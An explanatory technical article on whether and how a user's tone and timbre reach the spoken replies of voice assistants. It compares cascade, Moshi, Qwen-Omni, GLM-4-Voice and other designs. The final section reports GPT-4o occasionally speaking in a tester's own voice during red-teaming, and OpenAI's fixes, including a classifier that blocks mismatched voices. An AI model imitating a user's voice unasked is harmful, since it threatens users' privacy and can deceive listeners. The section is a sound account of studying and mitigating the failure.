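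COT-TTS was trained on about nine million samples from films, television and audio dramas in Chinese and English. For the final stage of training, the team selected about a million of the best samples and removed those with weak emotional expression. This makes sense for dubbing films, but it could make an assistant sound too dramatic when answering someone who sounds annoyed about a missing payment.

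Developers can also download models that accept audio as context. Sesame's *CSM 1B* (2025) generates speech from text and audio inputs, so a developer could include the user's turns in those inputs. The company's interactive voice demo uses a fine-tuned version of the model.

### What each side channel can copy

The more a side channel carries, the more closely the assistant can resemble its user.

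| Side channel | Pace, average pitch and loudness | Pitch contour | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured averages | Yes, in proportion | No | No |
| Emotion or style labels | Roughly | No | At most, a similar voice from a menu |
| Audio of earlier turns | Yes, if the tokens keep them | Possibly | Possibly |

The pitch contour is the way the voice rises and falls over an utterance. Suppose the woman's voice sinks steadily through "moves to Canada" and drops again on "Friday". Another speaker could have the same average pitch but a different contour, so a system that passes on only the average can't reproduce hers. The label "sad" also leaves out the contour, whereas audio can preserve it. Given only the label, the synthesiser may produce a falling contour because sad speech in its training data often had one, but it would use the same kind of contour for a sad user whose voice rose.

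Audio is also the hardest of the three to inspect. A developer can read the rule and the numbers when the pipeline passes measurements, and the log when it passes labels, but people can't interpret a list of audio tokens. The developer can still test whether the user's audio affects the reply by replacing it with a different reading of the same words and generating the reply again. They then have to infer from the results what the synthesiser responded to.

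The assistant's timbre depends on which recording the developer uses as the reference for its voice. A label such as "older woman, soft voice" could at most lead the language model to pick a similar voice, and X-Talk's tool for changing the assistant's timbre chooses among stored reference recordings. GPT-Talker and COT-TTS also take the timbre from a reference recording, and use the conversation for the manner of speaking. If a developer used a recording of the user as the reference, either system would try to answer in the user's voice.

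## How the user's voice reaches the reply in audio-token models

An end-to-end model generates both the words of its reply and how they are spoken, whereas GPT-Talker is given the words. Moshi is the best example to study in detail because Kyutai has published its design and weights. The model has two main parts, described in *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024). A codec, Mimi, turns sound into audio tokens and tokens back into sound. Between those two conversions, a pair of transformers, the kind of neural network behind text language models, predicts which tokens come next.

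### How Mimi turns sound into tokens

A recording reaches Mimi as a waveform, with 24,000 numbers for every second of sound. Mimi's encoder converts this into 12.5 frames a second, each covering 80 milliseconds, and represents each frame as a vector of 512 numbers. Those numbers could have any value, whereas a language model works by choosing from a fixed list. Mimi therefore describes each vector with eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks with 2,048 entries. Choosing one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so the bitrate is 1.1 kilobits per second:

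$$12.5 \times 8 \times 11 = 1100$$

The woman's bright reading of "My sister moves to Canada on Friday" lasts 2.5 seconds and becomes about 31 frames, or 250 tokens. Her sad reading lasts four seconds and becomes 50 frames, or 400 tokens. Even the shorter reading takes about 2,750 bits, while a label naming one of seven emotions takes fewer than three. Many of those 2,750 bits describe her words and the sound of the room, but plenty are left for her tone.

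A single codebook offering as many combinations would need $2^{88}$ entries. Residual quantisation gets by with short lists, because it describes the vector roughly and then corrects the error. You could describe a pitch of 187 Hz in the same way, with a list of hundreds, a list of tens and a list of units. The nearest hundred is 200, which is 13 too high. The nearest ten to −13 is −10, and the list of units supplies the remaining −3. For a vector $v$, where $e_{k,j}$ is entry *j* of codebook *k*, the procedure is:

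$$u_0 = v, \qquad c_k = \arg\min_j \lVert u_{k-1} - e_{k,j} \rVert, \qquad u_k = u_{k-1} - e_{k,c_k}$$

The token $c_k$ is the index of the entry closest to what the earlier codebooks have not captured, and $u_k$ is the error left for the next codebook. To reconstruct the audio, Mimi adds the chosen entries and passes the sum to its decoder.

### Why the first codebook leans towards content

Only seven of Mimi's codebooks form a chain like this. The first codebook belongs to a separate, parallel quantiser. Kyutai also trained its output to resemble the internal values of WavLM, a model that, like HuBERT, learns from speech without transcripts. Because such values correlate strongly with linguistic content, the first codebook came to represent mainly what someone says. The other seven were not trained to match WavLM. They help the decoder reproduce the recording, which requires details such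 as the speaker's pitch and timbre. Researchers call tokens from the first codebook semantic and tokens from the other seven acoustic.

Défossez and colleagues measured the effect by checking whether the first codebook places two recordings of a syllable such as "beg" closer to each other than to "bag". The error rate was 23.3% without the WavLM training and 6.5% with it. But the training reduced sound quality, because the first codebook was still part of the chain and the others could encode only what it left over. Moving it out of the chain raised listeners' quality rating from 57.8 to 64.0 out of 100, but also raised the error rate to 8.1%.

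"Semantic" is a misleading name for these tokens. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared words that sound alike, such as "accept" and "except", with words that mean the same, such as "big" and "large". Mimi and three other codecs preserved much more information about sound than about meaning. The WavLM training led Mimi's first codebook to encode speech sounds, and the transformers have to derive the meaning.

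The division between content and voice is also incomplete. Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Kanade*, combined Mimi's first-codebook tokens from one recording with the remaining tokens from another person's recording. The output largely reproduced the second recording, including its words, whereas a clean division would have produced the first person's words in the second person's voice. The word error rate against the first person's sentence was 120% (it can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors).

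Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, measured how much of the uncertainty about which speech sound someone is making is removed by knowing the token. The share was 0.84 for the first codebook and between 0.56 and 0.67 for the seven acoustic codebooks. Small samples inflate this measure, and theirs had 113 recordings of two sentences. Randomly shuffled tokens from the first codebook scored 0.22 to 0.29, and the team reports no such baseline for the other seven. Still, the results suggest that deleting the acoustic tokens from Moshi's input to remove the user's voice would also remove some of the words.

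### One step of Moshi

Moshi handles three streams at once: the user's audio, its own audio, and the text of its own speech. It adds to its side of the conversation in steps of 80 milliseconds:

1. Mimi encodes the latest sound from the user's microphone as eight tokens.
2. The large transformer, which grew out of a text model with seven billion parameters, takes in those eight tokens, the eight audio tokens Moshi produced in the previous step, and the previous text token. It looks up a vector for each of the 17 tokens and adds the vectors together. From this sum and those of earlier steps, reaching back about four minutes, it computes a single vector, $z_s$, that summarises the conversation so far.
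3. It uses $z_s$ to predict the next text token.
4. A smaller transformer takes $z_s$ and the new text token and predicts Moshi's next semantic token. It then predicts the seven acoustic tokens one at a time, each with access to the ones before it.
5. Mimi decodes Moshi's audio tokens into sound.

The acoustic tokens run one step behind the semantic token, which improved the generated speech in the team's tests. This lag brings the shortest possible delay to 160 milliseconds, though in practice the delay is about 200 milliseconds.

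The user's voice enters at the second step. To see where it can go from there, let $a_s$ stand for the user's eight tokens at step *s*, $y_s$ for Moshi's text token, and $r_s$ for the eight audio tokens Moshi generates, $r_{s,1}$ to $r_{s,8}$. The subscript $<s$ means everything before step *s*. The probability of Moshi's next piece of speech is then:

$$p(y_s, r_s \mid y_{<s}, r_{<s}, a_{<s}) = p(y_s \mid y_{<s}, r_{<s}, \underbrace{a_{<s}}_{\text{user's voice}}) \prod_{q=1}^{8} p(r_{s,q} \mid y_{\le s}, r_{<s}, r_{s,<q}, \underbrace{a_{<s}}_{\text{user's voice}})$$

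The user's pitch or timbre can influence the reply through the marked term, which appears twice. In the first factor, the woman's tone can change which words Moshi generates. In the second, it can change how Moshi pronounces those words. The corresponding factor for a cascade's synthesiser was $p(R \mid Y)$, in which the reply depends only on its text.

The user's voice can also affect the reply mid-sentence. If the woman's voice starts to shake while Moshi is asking about the packing, her new tokens become part of $a_{<s}$ within a step or two, and Moshi could soften the rest of the question. A turn-based cascade would have to wait until its next reply to adjust.

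### Why predicting text first doesn't close the route

Moshi predicts a text token before the matching audio, a method Kyutai calls "inner monologue". This greatly improves the content of Moshi's answers, roughly tripling accuracy on three sets of spoken questions (from 9.2% to 26.6% on one of them). It might also make Moshi seem like a cascade, with text in the middle and a synthesiser at the end.

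Moshi's inner monologue covers only its own speech. Défossez and colleagues left out a transcript of the user because producing one in real time would be difficult, and relying on a separate recogniser would contradict their end-to-end approach. The user's speech is therefore never available only as text.

The part of Moshi that speaks also receives more than text. Suppose both of the woman's recordings lead Moshi to the words "That's a big change." A cascade's synthesiser would receive identical input both times. Moshi's smaller transformer receives the same text tokens but a different $z_s$, because the large transformer computed it from the tokens of her bright recording in one case and her sad recording in the other. To block this route, a designer would have to keep information about the user's voice out of the smaller transformer's input, as some models do by separating listening from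 speaking.

Moshi's text stream also encodes when each word starts. Each text token belongs to a particular 80-millisecond step, but people say only three or four text tokens' worth of words per second, so Moshi fills the remaining steps with padding markers. These make up about 65% of the stream in English conversation. If "change" begins four steps after "big", the gap is 320 milliseconds, and if it begins six steps after, the gap is 480. Moshi therefore partly settles its speaking rate while it predicts the text, and the user's pace can influence that prediction through $a_{<s}$. This influence on timing is not visible in the words of the inner monologue if the padding is removed.

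### What the tokens keep

The transformers can respond only to what survives in the tokens. One way to find out what survives is to decode the tokens and compare the result with the original recording. Huang and colleagues did this with recordings from audiobooks, using all eight of Mimi's codebooks and then only the first four or the first two:

| Codebooks used | Correlation with original pitch | Similarity to original speaker | Word error rate |
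|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 14.7% |

When a voice is decoded from all eight codebooks, as in Moshi, its pitch follows the original almost exactly, and a speaker recognition model identifies it as the same person. Moshi therefore probably receives much of the woman's pitch contour, which an emotion label would discard. The later codebooks carry a good part of this information.

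Reading prosody directly from the tokens gives less favourable results. Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, made 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time", varying the pitch, length and glide of the last syllable. They then tried to identify each version's settings from the five versions with the most similar tokens. This gave the right length 92.3% of the time, the right pitch 15.5% and the right glide 8.1%.

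Mimi's decoder recovers pitch well from the tokens, so these numbers don't show that Mimi discards it. The decoder has learnt what the tokens stand for, whereas the method behind these numbers treats them as unrelated labels and counts two tokens for nearly the same sound as a complete mismatch. The pitches also ranged from 100 to 490 Hz in steps of 10 Hz, so an answer that was off by one step counted as wrong, and random guessing would be right only about one time in forty. The high score for length means less than it seems, since a longer syllable takes up more frames, as Ballier and colleagues point out.

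*Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) notes that some researchers find prosody in semantic tokens and others don't, and attributes the disagreement to tests whose results depend heavily on the training data and the decoder. The relevant measure for Moshi is how much prosody its large transformer can extract from the tokens. Neither experiment tested that transformer, which is far more capable than a search for similar tokens.

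Mimi's tokens also clearly reflect the speaker's timbre. Ballier and colleagues encoded a collection of American English sentences and found that 31% of the tokens in use in the second codebook occurred only in men's speech or only in women's, compared with 9% in the first. Shi and colleagues found that information about the speaker accumulates from one codebook to the next, though they ran Mimi at four times Moshi's bitrate.

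The available evidence on emotion and accent comes from other tokens. *Emotion-Aware Quantization for Discrete Speech Representations* (2026) describes quantisation as weakening emotional cues without removing them all. In *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied accent in tokens derived from HuBERT and Whisper. They checked, for example, whether the tokens for "water" from two Scottish speakers resembled each other more than those from a Southern English speaker. Accent was easiest to detect in tokens from HuBERT's early-to-middle layers, and training a model to recognise speech removed much of the accent information. This is to be expected, since a recogniser should write "water" whatever the speaker's accent. An end-to-end model that takes its tokens from a speech recogniser could therefore miss some of the user's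 accent, even though it never produces a transcript.

Developers can also choose tokens that keep prosody and drop the speaker's identity. Huang and colleagues' tokeniser, Kanade, puts speech sounds and prosody into one stream of tokens and the constant qualities of the voice into a separate vector. A classifier identified the right speaker less than 1% of the time from the tokens alone, compared with about 79% from the vector alone. In a voice assistant built on Kanade, the language model would receive only the tokens, and the decoder would use the same voice vector for every reply. The woman's falling pitch could still affect the answer, but very little of her timbre could. *Phonological Tokenizer* (2026) reports a similar result with a different design, in which emotion remained recognisable from the tokens but the speaker mostly did not. The features of a user's voice that an assistant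 could mirror therefore depend on which kind of audio tokens it uses.

### What is known about GPT-4o and Gemini

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can draw this kind of map for the assistants that most people use. The descriptions "single model" for GPT-4o and "native audio" for Google's Live models imply that the user's audio reaches them without first becoming a transcript, but neither company has published details comparable to Kyutai's, such as:

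- how many tokens represent a second of speech, and what those tokens retain
- whether the user's audio enters as tokens at all, or as vectors that skip the losses of quantisation
- whether the model writes text before it speaks, and what else the part that speaks receives
- which conversations the model learnt from.

GPT-4o and Moshi do not necessarily share a design, although researchers, including Shi and colleagues, often mention them together. On rare occasions, GPT-4o spoke in a tester's voice. This is indirect evidence about its design, because it shows that information about timbre could pass from input to output, which would be impossible with a transcript alone. Moshi's published design shows that the same is possible in that model.

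### What the design leaves to training

Moshi's design permits acoustic mirroring but does not by itself produce it. The inputs to each prediction include the user's audio tokens, and the model's weights determine whether Moshi speeds up when the user does, slows down instead, or responds only to the words.

Different parts of Moshi's training affect mirroring differently. One part used 2,000 hours of telephone calls between people, with each caller on a separate channel. Like GPT-Talker's dialogues, these calls could teach the model any mirroring the speakers did.

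Moshi is trained to predict the user's tokens as well as its own, although in live use the system discards its predictions of the user's tokens and uses the real audio instead. This training encourages the model to track how the user sounds, whether or not that affects its own voice. The incentive is weak for fine vocal detail, because training weights errors in semantic tokens 100 times as heavily as errors in acoustic tokens.

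The last stage of training used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, in which Moshi always has the same voice while the user's varies. In some dialogues the user asks for an angry voice or a pirate's, so Moshi learns to change its delivery in response to the user's words. To prepare Moshi for different microphones and distances, Kyutai also changed the volume of the user's channel, but not Moshi's, at random by −24 to +15 decibels in half of the examples. In those examples the user's volume is a poor guide to how loud Moshi should be, so copying it would make Moshi's predictions worse. The random changes did not affect the user's pitch or pace, so this step did not similarly discourage Moshi from copying those.

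## End-to-end models with a text stage inside

Moshi predicts text before sound, but the user's audio still influences both. Other models that developers call end-to-end separate listening from speaking more strictly. The strictest pass only text between the two, so you can't tell from the label "end-to-end" whether a user's tone can reach the assistant's voice.

Designers keep a text stage because language models have learnt most of what they know from text, and teaching them to speak tends to make them worse at answering questions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE2*, collected results on one set of spoken questions for several speaking models and the text models they grew out of. Moshi kept 83.1% of its text model's accuracy. Mini-Omni, which generates text and audio in parallel, kept 29.7%. (The tests differed in their set-up, so only the broad pattern is reliable.)

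The woman's raised pitch and her timbre in the bright recording show what each design lets through. An assistant could mirror the pitch and copy the timbre.

### Speech in, text out

Ultravox takes in speech but outputs only text, so a developer has to attach a synthesiser to produce spoken replies. Developers can run part of a larger model in the same way. The tutorial *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) describes running Qwen3-Omni, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, without the half that produces speech. The model produced a text answer to a spoken question in about half a second, but needed an external synthesiser to turn it into speech.

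A cascade has two text bottlenecks, the transcript and the written reply, where only text can pass through. This design removes the transcript bottleneck. The language model receives vectors computed from the recording, so the raised pitch can get further than it would in a cascade. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model in the same family, could name a speaker's tone. The model was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It tended to mislabel sad speech as "sleepy", which suggests that the low energy and slow pace had reached the model.

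The second bottleneck remains. If *Y* is the text of the reply, then:

$$p(R \mid A) = \sum_{Y} p(Y \mid A)\, p(R \mid Y), \qquad I(A;R) \le I(A;Y)$$

The woman's raised pitch can affect how the assistant sounds only by changing what the assistant says. This could also happen in a plain cascade, if her pitch added an exclamation mark to the transcript and that changed the reply. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, criticise models with a text-to-speech system attached because the language model controls the content of the speech but not its style.

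A developer can get more vocal information through the text stage by having the language model write delivery instructions as well as words, much as X-Talk does. An instruction such as "Warmly, and a little higher than usual" would bring back some of the raised pitch. Text can't carry the sound of the speaker's timbre, though the model could still pick a similar voice from a menu.

### Thinkers and talkers

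With Qwen2.5-Omni, the Qwen team introduced a design that has since spread to other models. A language model called the "thinker" takes in the user's audio and writes the reply. A "talker" then turns the reply into speech tokens.

Papers use these names for designs whose talkers receive different inputs. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) defines the design with a formula in which the talker receives only the text of the reply, which would make it an ordinary synthesiser. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the talker in Qwen2.5-Omni receives both the text and "high-dimensional representations" from the thinker, and shares the thinker's record of the whole conversation.

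The representations that accompany the text are hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes on the way to choosing each token. Like the vector $z_s$ in Moshi, they depend on the user's audio as well as the text, so the hidden state behind "big" in "That's a big change" can differ between the woman's two recordings. If $h_j$ is the hidden state behind token $y_j$, the design looks like this:

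$$h_j = f(A, y_{<j}), \qquad p(R \mid A) = \sum_{Y} p(Y \mid A)\, p(R \mid Y, h_1, \ldots, h_n)$$

The second factor now depends on the recording too, through the hidden states.

Developers combine the two inputs in simple ways. The model in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) converts each hidden state to the size the talker expects and adds it to the vector for the corresponding piece of text. The small open model in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) multiplies the thinker's contribution by a number learnt in training before adding it to the talker's own audio tokens.

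InteractiveOmni, from SenseTime, has one of the narrower channels between its language model and its speech model. The language model passes on five text tokens at a time with their hidden states, and the speech model turns them into 25 speech tokens (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *InteractiveOmni*). The team says the hidden states can make the speech more emotionally expressive. But the woman's raised pitch can get through only if it survives in these hidden states, which mainly serve to choose the next word. The team trained the whole system together, which can teach the language model to keep her pitch there if that makes the speech better. Otherwise, the hidden states need to keep only as much of her pitch as affects the wording. Her timbre is even less likely to survive, because who is speaking rarely matters to the choice of a word. These are inferences from the design, because pitch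 and timbre can end up in a hidden state without anyone deliberately putting them there, and they can't be read off it directly.

#### What the talker receives in newer Qwen models

In the Qwen team's next model, the talker receives the thinker's text itself instead of the thinker's representations of that text, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). It also receives the thinker's representations of audio and images. One reason for the change was to let developers check or edit the text before the talker says it, for example with a safety filter. The team also argues that a text token and its representation hold practically the same information.

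That argument works for a token's basic vector, which is the same wherever the token appears. It is less convincing for a hidden state, which also reflects the conversation around the token. Dropping the hidden states behind the reply therefore removes one way for the woman's tone to reach the talker. But the talker receives audio representations of her recording, which can convey her raised pitch more directly than the hidden state behind "big" could.

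Qwen3.5-Omni (2026) keeps this arrangement. Its talker works from the text of earlier turns, representations of the user's audio, and the reply text as the thinker generates it. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) claims that this lets the talker adjust its prosody, loudness and emotion to the conversation, which could mean either matching an angry caller's tone or calming the caller down. *XBot-Omni* (2026) presents a model for robots that adopts Qwen3.5-Omni's approach to generating speech.

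The encoder could still lose the woman's pitch at the start, when it turns her recording into vectors. Speech recognition data made up 90% of the training data for Qwen3-Omni's encoder, and training on that task does little to make an encoder preserve a speaker's mood. The other 10% was for understanding audio more broadly. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio paired with text from a speech recogniser, and it produces one vector for every 160 milliseconds of sound. The team later trained this encoder together with the language model, which may have helped it recover some prosody.

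Another part of Qwen3.5-Omni's training probably makes the thinker's wording less sensitive to tone. The team found that the model answered spoken questions worse than written ones, so they trained it to answer each spoken question as it had answered the written version. If the training data included both of the woman's recordings, the thinker would learn to answer them alike, because the written version would be the same for each. This stage trains the thinker but not the talker, so the assistant could use the same words for both recordings and still say them in a higher voice after the bright one.

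The user's timbre may also reach the talker. According to the Qwen3-Omni report, the talker receives audio features partly to preserve a speaker's prosody and timbre in translation. In conversation, other parts of the system favour an assigned voice. Qwen3.5-Omni's talker has its own prompt, which can specify the target voice with a description or a sample in audio tokens, and its training ends with fine-tuning on particular speakers. None of this removes the user's timbre from the talker's input, so whether the talker keeps to the assigned voice depends on what it has learnt.

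### Text and speech in one sequence

GLM-4-Voice, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses a single language model with no separate talker. The model takes in the user's speech as tokens, then alternates between generating 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens. A decoder turns the speech tokens into sound. As in Moshi, the text guides the speech, but the user's speech tokens remain available while the model generates its own. The main obstacle to vocal mirroring comes earlier, when the system converts the user's recording into tokens.

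Zeng and colleagues made their tokeniser from Whisper. They put a codebook in the middle of its encoder, so that the rest of the model had to work from the chosen entries, and trained the model to keep recognising speech. The tokeniser produces 12.5 frames a second, as Mimi does, but uses one token per frame instead of eight. Its bit rate is 175 bits per second, compared with Mimi's 1,100, so the woman's bright recording takes about 440 bits instead of 2,750.

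As with accent, training for speech recognition does little to make the tokeniser use those bits to encode her mood or timbre. The tokeniser is more likely to keep some pitch movements, because its training data include Mandarin, in which pitch distinguishes one word from another.

Tests of the decoded audio suggest that some detail is lost. Audio rebuilt from GLM-4-Voice's tokens scored higher than audio rebuilt from Mimi's on an automatic estimate of speech quality (3.39 versus 2.89), but lower on similarity to the original recording (2.52 versus 2.82). You would expect this if GLM-4-Voice's decoder replaced missing detail with plausible substitutes.

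Still, the tokens must carry some prosody. GLM-4-Voice uses the same tokens for its own speech, and users can ask it to change its emotion, intonation or speed. Its decoder works from the tokens and the speech it has just produced, so a request for a happier voice can take effect only by changing the tokens. The woman's pace survives almost automatically, because slower speech takes more tokens. Her raised pitch probably survives in part, but her timbre probably doesn't. Even if it did, the decoder would use the voice of the single speaker it was fine-tuned on.

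Step-Audio 2, from the company StepFun, also alternates between text and audio tokens, but takes in the user's speech differently. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) says GLM-4-Voice neglects information beyond the words. StepFun trained its own encoder to estimate a speaker's age and gender as well as to recognise speech, so training favoured keeping pitch and some timbre. The language model receives the encoder's vectors directly, at 12.5 a second, rather than as entries from a codebook. The woman's raised pitch can therefore reach the part that generates the assistant's speech. StepFun also trained the model on synthetic conversations built from scripts with emotion descriptions, to help it respond to how users sound.

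It is less clear where the user's timbre would stop. Step-Audio 2 can search a voice library and switch to the timbre of a clip it finds there. If the language model passes on that timbre in its output tokens, it could pass on the user's in the same way. But those tokens probably carry little timbre, because they come from the tokeniser of CosyVoice 2, a speech synthesiser, and CosyVoice's tokens, like GLM-4-Voice's, are shaped by training on speech recognition. The clip may instead go straight to the decoder that produces the sound, in which case the user's timbre would stop at the language model.

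### Prosody attached to each word

Speech tokens greatly outnumber the text tokens for the same words. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 3.32 text tokens per second in English audiobooks, while speech tokenisers usually produce 12.5 to 50. Some designers therefore leave the words as text and attach a small amount of information about how the speaker said each one.

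Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PROSODYLM*, do this with measurements. Their model, ProsodyLM, first uses Whisper to transcribe the speech. After the text of each sentence, it adds the length of the pauses and five numbers for every word:

- the average duration of the word's speech sounds
- the range of its pitch
- its median pitch
- the slope of its pitch, as a straight line
- its energy, which is close to loudness.

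Each number takes one of 512 levels, or 9 bits, so a word gets 45 bits. "My sister moves to Canada on Friday" has seven words and gets 315 bits, not counting the pauses. That is less than GLM-4-Voice uses for the bright recording, but all 315 bits describe prosody. If the woman raises her pitch, the median-pitch numbers go up, and anyone can check this by reading them. All these numbers resemble the averages in Levitan's side channel, but they describe each word separately and go to the language model, which generates the same kind of numbers for its own speech.

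Qian and colleagues tested whether prosody carries over from one turn to another in dialogues between two characters. They gave ProsodyLM a recording of each character's first line, one high-pitched and one low-pitched, and had it voice the next two lines. The characters' average pitch in those lines differed by 47.9 (apparently in hertz). The difference was 1.56 when the model used GLM-4-Voice's tokens and 0.73 when it used Mimi's. ProsodyLM also preserved a difference in speaking rate, but no clear difference in energy.

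This shows that pitch in an earlier turn can affect pitch in a later one, but it isn't mirroring, because Tom and Mary each kept their own way of speaking instead of sounding more alike. The comparison also favours ProsodyLM, because it had generated the recordings of the first lines. All three versions learnt about speech from some 30,000 hours of audiobooks, while Moshi trained on about seven million hours of audio. So Mimi's poor result suggests that prosody is hard to learn from its tokens with limited data, not that Moshi can't learn it.

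The measurements leave out voice quality, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. If the woman's sad voice were breathy or hoarse, ProsodyLM would pass on its pitch, pace and loudness but not the breathiness or hoarseness. Nearly all of her timbre is lost at the same point. The language model receives only one separate fact about the speaker, her average pitch, which helps it distinguish a naturally high voice from one that has risen in pitch.

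TASTE2, a model by Chen and colleagues at MediaTek Research and National Taiwan University, pairs every text token with a vector that represents how that piece of text sounded. The model learns during training what the vectors should record. For the user's turn, a speech recogniser supplies the text and a second component computes the vectors from the audio. The language model takes these pairs as input and predicts its reply in the same form. A synthesiser adapted from CosyVoice 2 then turns five pairs at a time into 0.6 seconds of speech.

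The team built the vectors from codebook entries to limit how much detail they can hold. Without this limit, the synthesiser's first stage predicted 46.83% of speech units correctly, up from 23.56%. But the language model couldn't learn to predict such detailed vectors, and its accuracy on text fell from 38.67% to 9.16%. A design with a route for prosody may therefore still have to leave out some of it so that the language model can learn the rest.

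TASTE2 mostly preserves pace. Before dialogue training, it continued unfinished sentences spoken in eight styles, and three people rated the continuations from 1 to 5. Fast speech averaged 4.87 and slow speech 4.27, while happy speech averaged 3.80, sad speech 3.56 and angry speech 2.00. Each style had only five sentences, and only two of the angry ones produced usable audio.

After the dialogue training, the team asked two versions of the model to speak in each style. Fast speech averaged 4.15 in one and 3.53 in the other, but happy speech got only 1.67 in both. Speaking happily on request differs from continuing a happy sentence, so the drop doesn't prove that training removed anything. The team did not test whether TASTE2 adapts to a user's tone without being asked.

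It also did not test raised pitch separately. The vectors could represent raised pitch, and the ratings for happy speech suggest that they do to some extent. The woman's timbre probably does not reach the synthesiser's last stages, which the team took unchanged from CosyVoice 2. It would first have to pass through that system's speech units, which mainly represent content.

### What crosses from listening to speaking

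In this table, "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from the published design that no experiment described here has tested directly. The tone and timbre columns show whether each could pass through, regardless of what the model has learnt to do with it.

| Design | What reaches the speaking part | Can tone pass? | Can timbre pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in, text out (Ultravox, or Qwen3-Omni's thinker alone) | The reply's text and any delivery instructions | Only through wording or instructions | No, except as a choice of a similar voice |
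| InteractiveOmni | The reply's text and the hidden states behind it | Possibly (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Text, representations of the user's audio, and a voice prompt | Yes, if the encoder keeps it (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) |
| GLM-4-Voice | Text and the user's speech tokens, at 175 bits per second | Pace yes, pitch in part (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Step-Audio 2 | Text and vectors from the user's audio | Yes (inferred) | As far as the language model, probably not into the reply (inferred) |
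| ProsodyLM | Words, pauses, five measurements per word, and the speaker's average pitch | Yes, except voice quality | No, apart from average pitch |
| TASTE2 | Text tokens, each with one vector | Pace yes, emotion in part (inferred from continuations) | Probably not (inferred) |

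## When the assistant speaks in the user's own voice

Text can't carry timbre, so if an assistant answers a user in her own voice, the sound of her recording must have reached the part of the system that generates speech. Voice copying is the clearest evidence of this acoustic route, and the best-known case is GPT-4o.

### What happened with GPT-4o

Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for ways GPT-4o could cause harm. During testing, OpenAI observed "rare instances" in which the model unintentionally spoke in a voice like the user's. In the clip OpenAI published, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

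OpenAI linked some cases to short, often inaudible messages from the user. People produce these when they cough or use the assistant somewhere noisy, such as a car. Voice conversations also have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled.

OpenAI doesn't report how many cases there were or how closely the copied voices matched the originals. It later built a test set that included clips in which the model had "used a voice from the prompt", so its staff evidently had several examples and traced the voices to the input. This is evidence against the possibility that the model had drifted into another voice that happened to resemble the tester's.

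### Why next-token prediction can copy a voice

OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-4o did this. The explanation below is an inference from how such models learn.

A model that generates audio tokens learns to predict how a recording continues. When someone is talking, the next fraction of a second usually contains the same person's voice, so a good prediction keeps the timbre. *AudioLM* (2022) describes a direct test in which a model received three seconds of audiobook speech and generated the next seven. A classifier recognised the original speaker in more than 92% of the continuations. The prompt contained both semantic tokens, which carried very little information about the speaker, and acoustic tokens.

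The more recent model in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) also keeps the prosody. Before any training as an assistant, it could continue a short clip in the same voice, with the same rhythm, intonation and tempo, and it kept background sounds such as applause. An assistant that slipped into continuing the woman's recording would therefore probably copy her pace and mood as well as her timbre.

Training as an assistant teaches the model that a different voice answers when the user stops. You can picture the next piece of audio, *r*, as coming from one of two predictions:

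$$p(r \mid c) = w\,p_{\text{user}}(r \mid c) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{assistant}}(r \mid c)$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far, and *w* is the probability the model gives to the user still speaking. Training pushes *w* towards zero when the assistant should answer, but *w* may not reach zero. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, it will occasionally pick one in the user's voice. That token becomes part of *c*, which makes another more likely.

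A cough or half a sentence is poor evidence that the user has finished speaking, so *w* should be higher after either. This fits the circumstances OpenAI noticed. Text chatbots can fail in a similar way, by writing the user's next message.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o correctly treats the turn as its own but imitates the wrong recording. It normally produces its assigned voice by imitating a recorded sample in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The user's recordings are in the same context as that sample.

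The words spoken in the copied voice would help to tell these two mistakes apart. They should be something the user might have said next if the model was continuing the user's turn, and an assistant's answer if it picked the wrong recording. A sudden "No!" sounds more like a user than an assistant, so the published clip is slight evidence for the first explanation, but one clip isn't enough to decide between them.

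Models can also hold information about a speaker's identity without copying the voice. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) applied a speaker recognition probe to the hidden states of full-duplex models and found substantial information about who was speaking, even in a model whose encoder came from a speech recogniser. Training an encoder to recognise words may therefore remove less of the user's timbre than one would expect. The paper proposes anonymising the user's voice as the audio streams in, which protects privacy and should also give the model less of the voice to copy.

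### How OpenAI tried to stop it

OpenAI's first measure was to train the model to keep its assigned voice, whatever the user sounded like. In all the audio data for post-training, the stage that turns a general model into an assistant, the ideal replies used the voice from the system message. This should make both of the mistakes described above less likely.

OpenAI also allowed only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. This prevents someone from uploading a recording of another person and having GPT-4o speak in that voice. It does less to prevent accidental copying, because the model still needs the user's audio to hold a conversation.

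The remaining safeguard is a classifier outside the model that checks the voice while GPT-4o is generating speech. If the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset, the classifier blocks the output and the system ends the conversation. OpenAI needed this check because its training had not solved the problem. The company wrote that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model".

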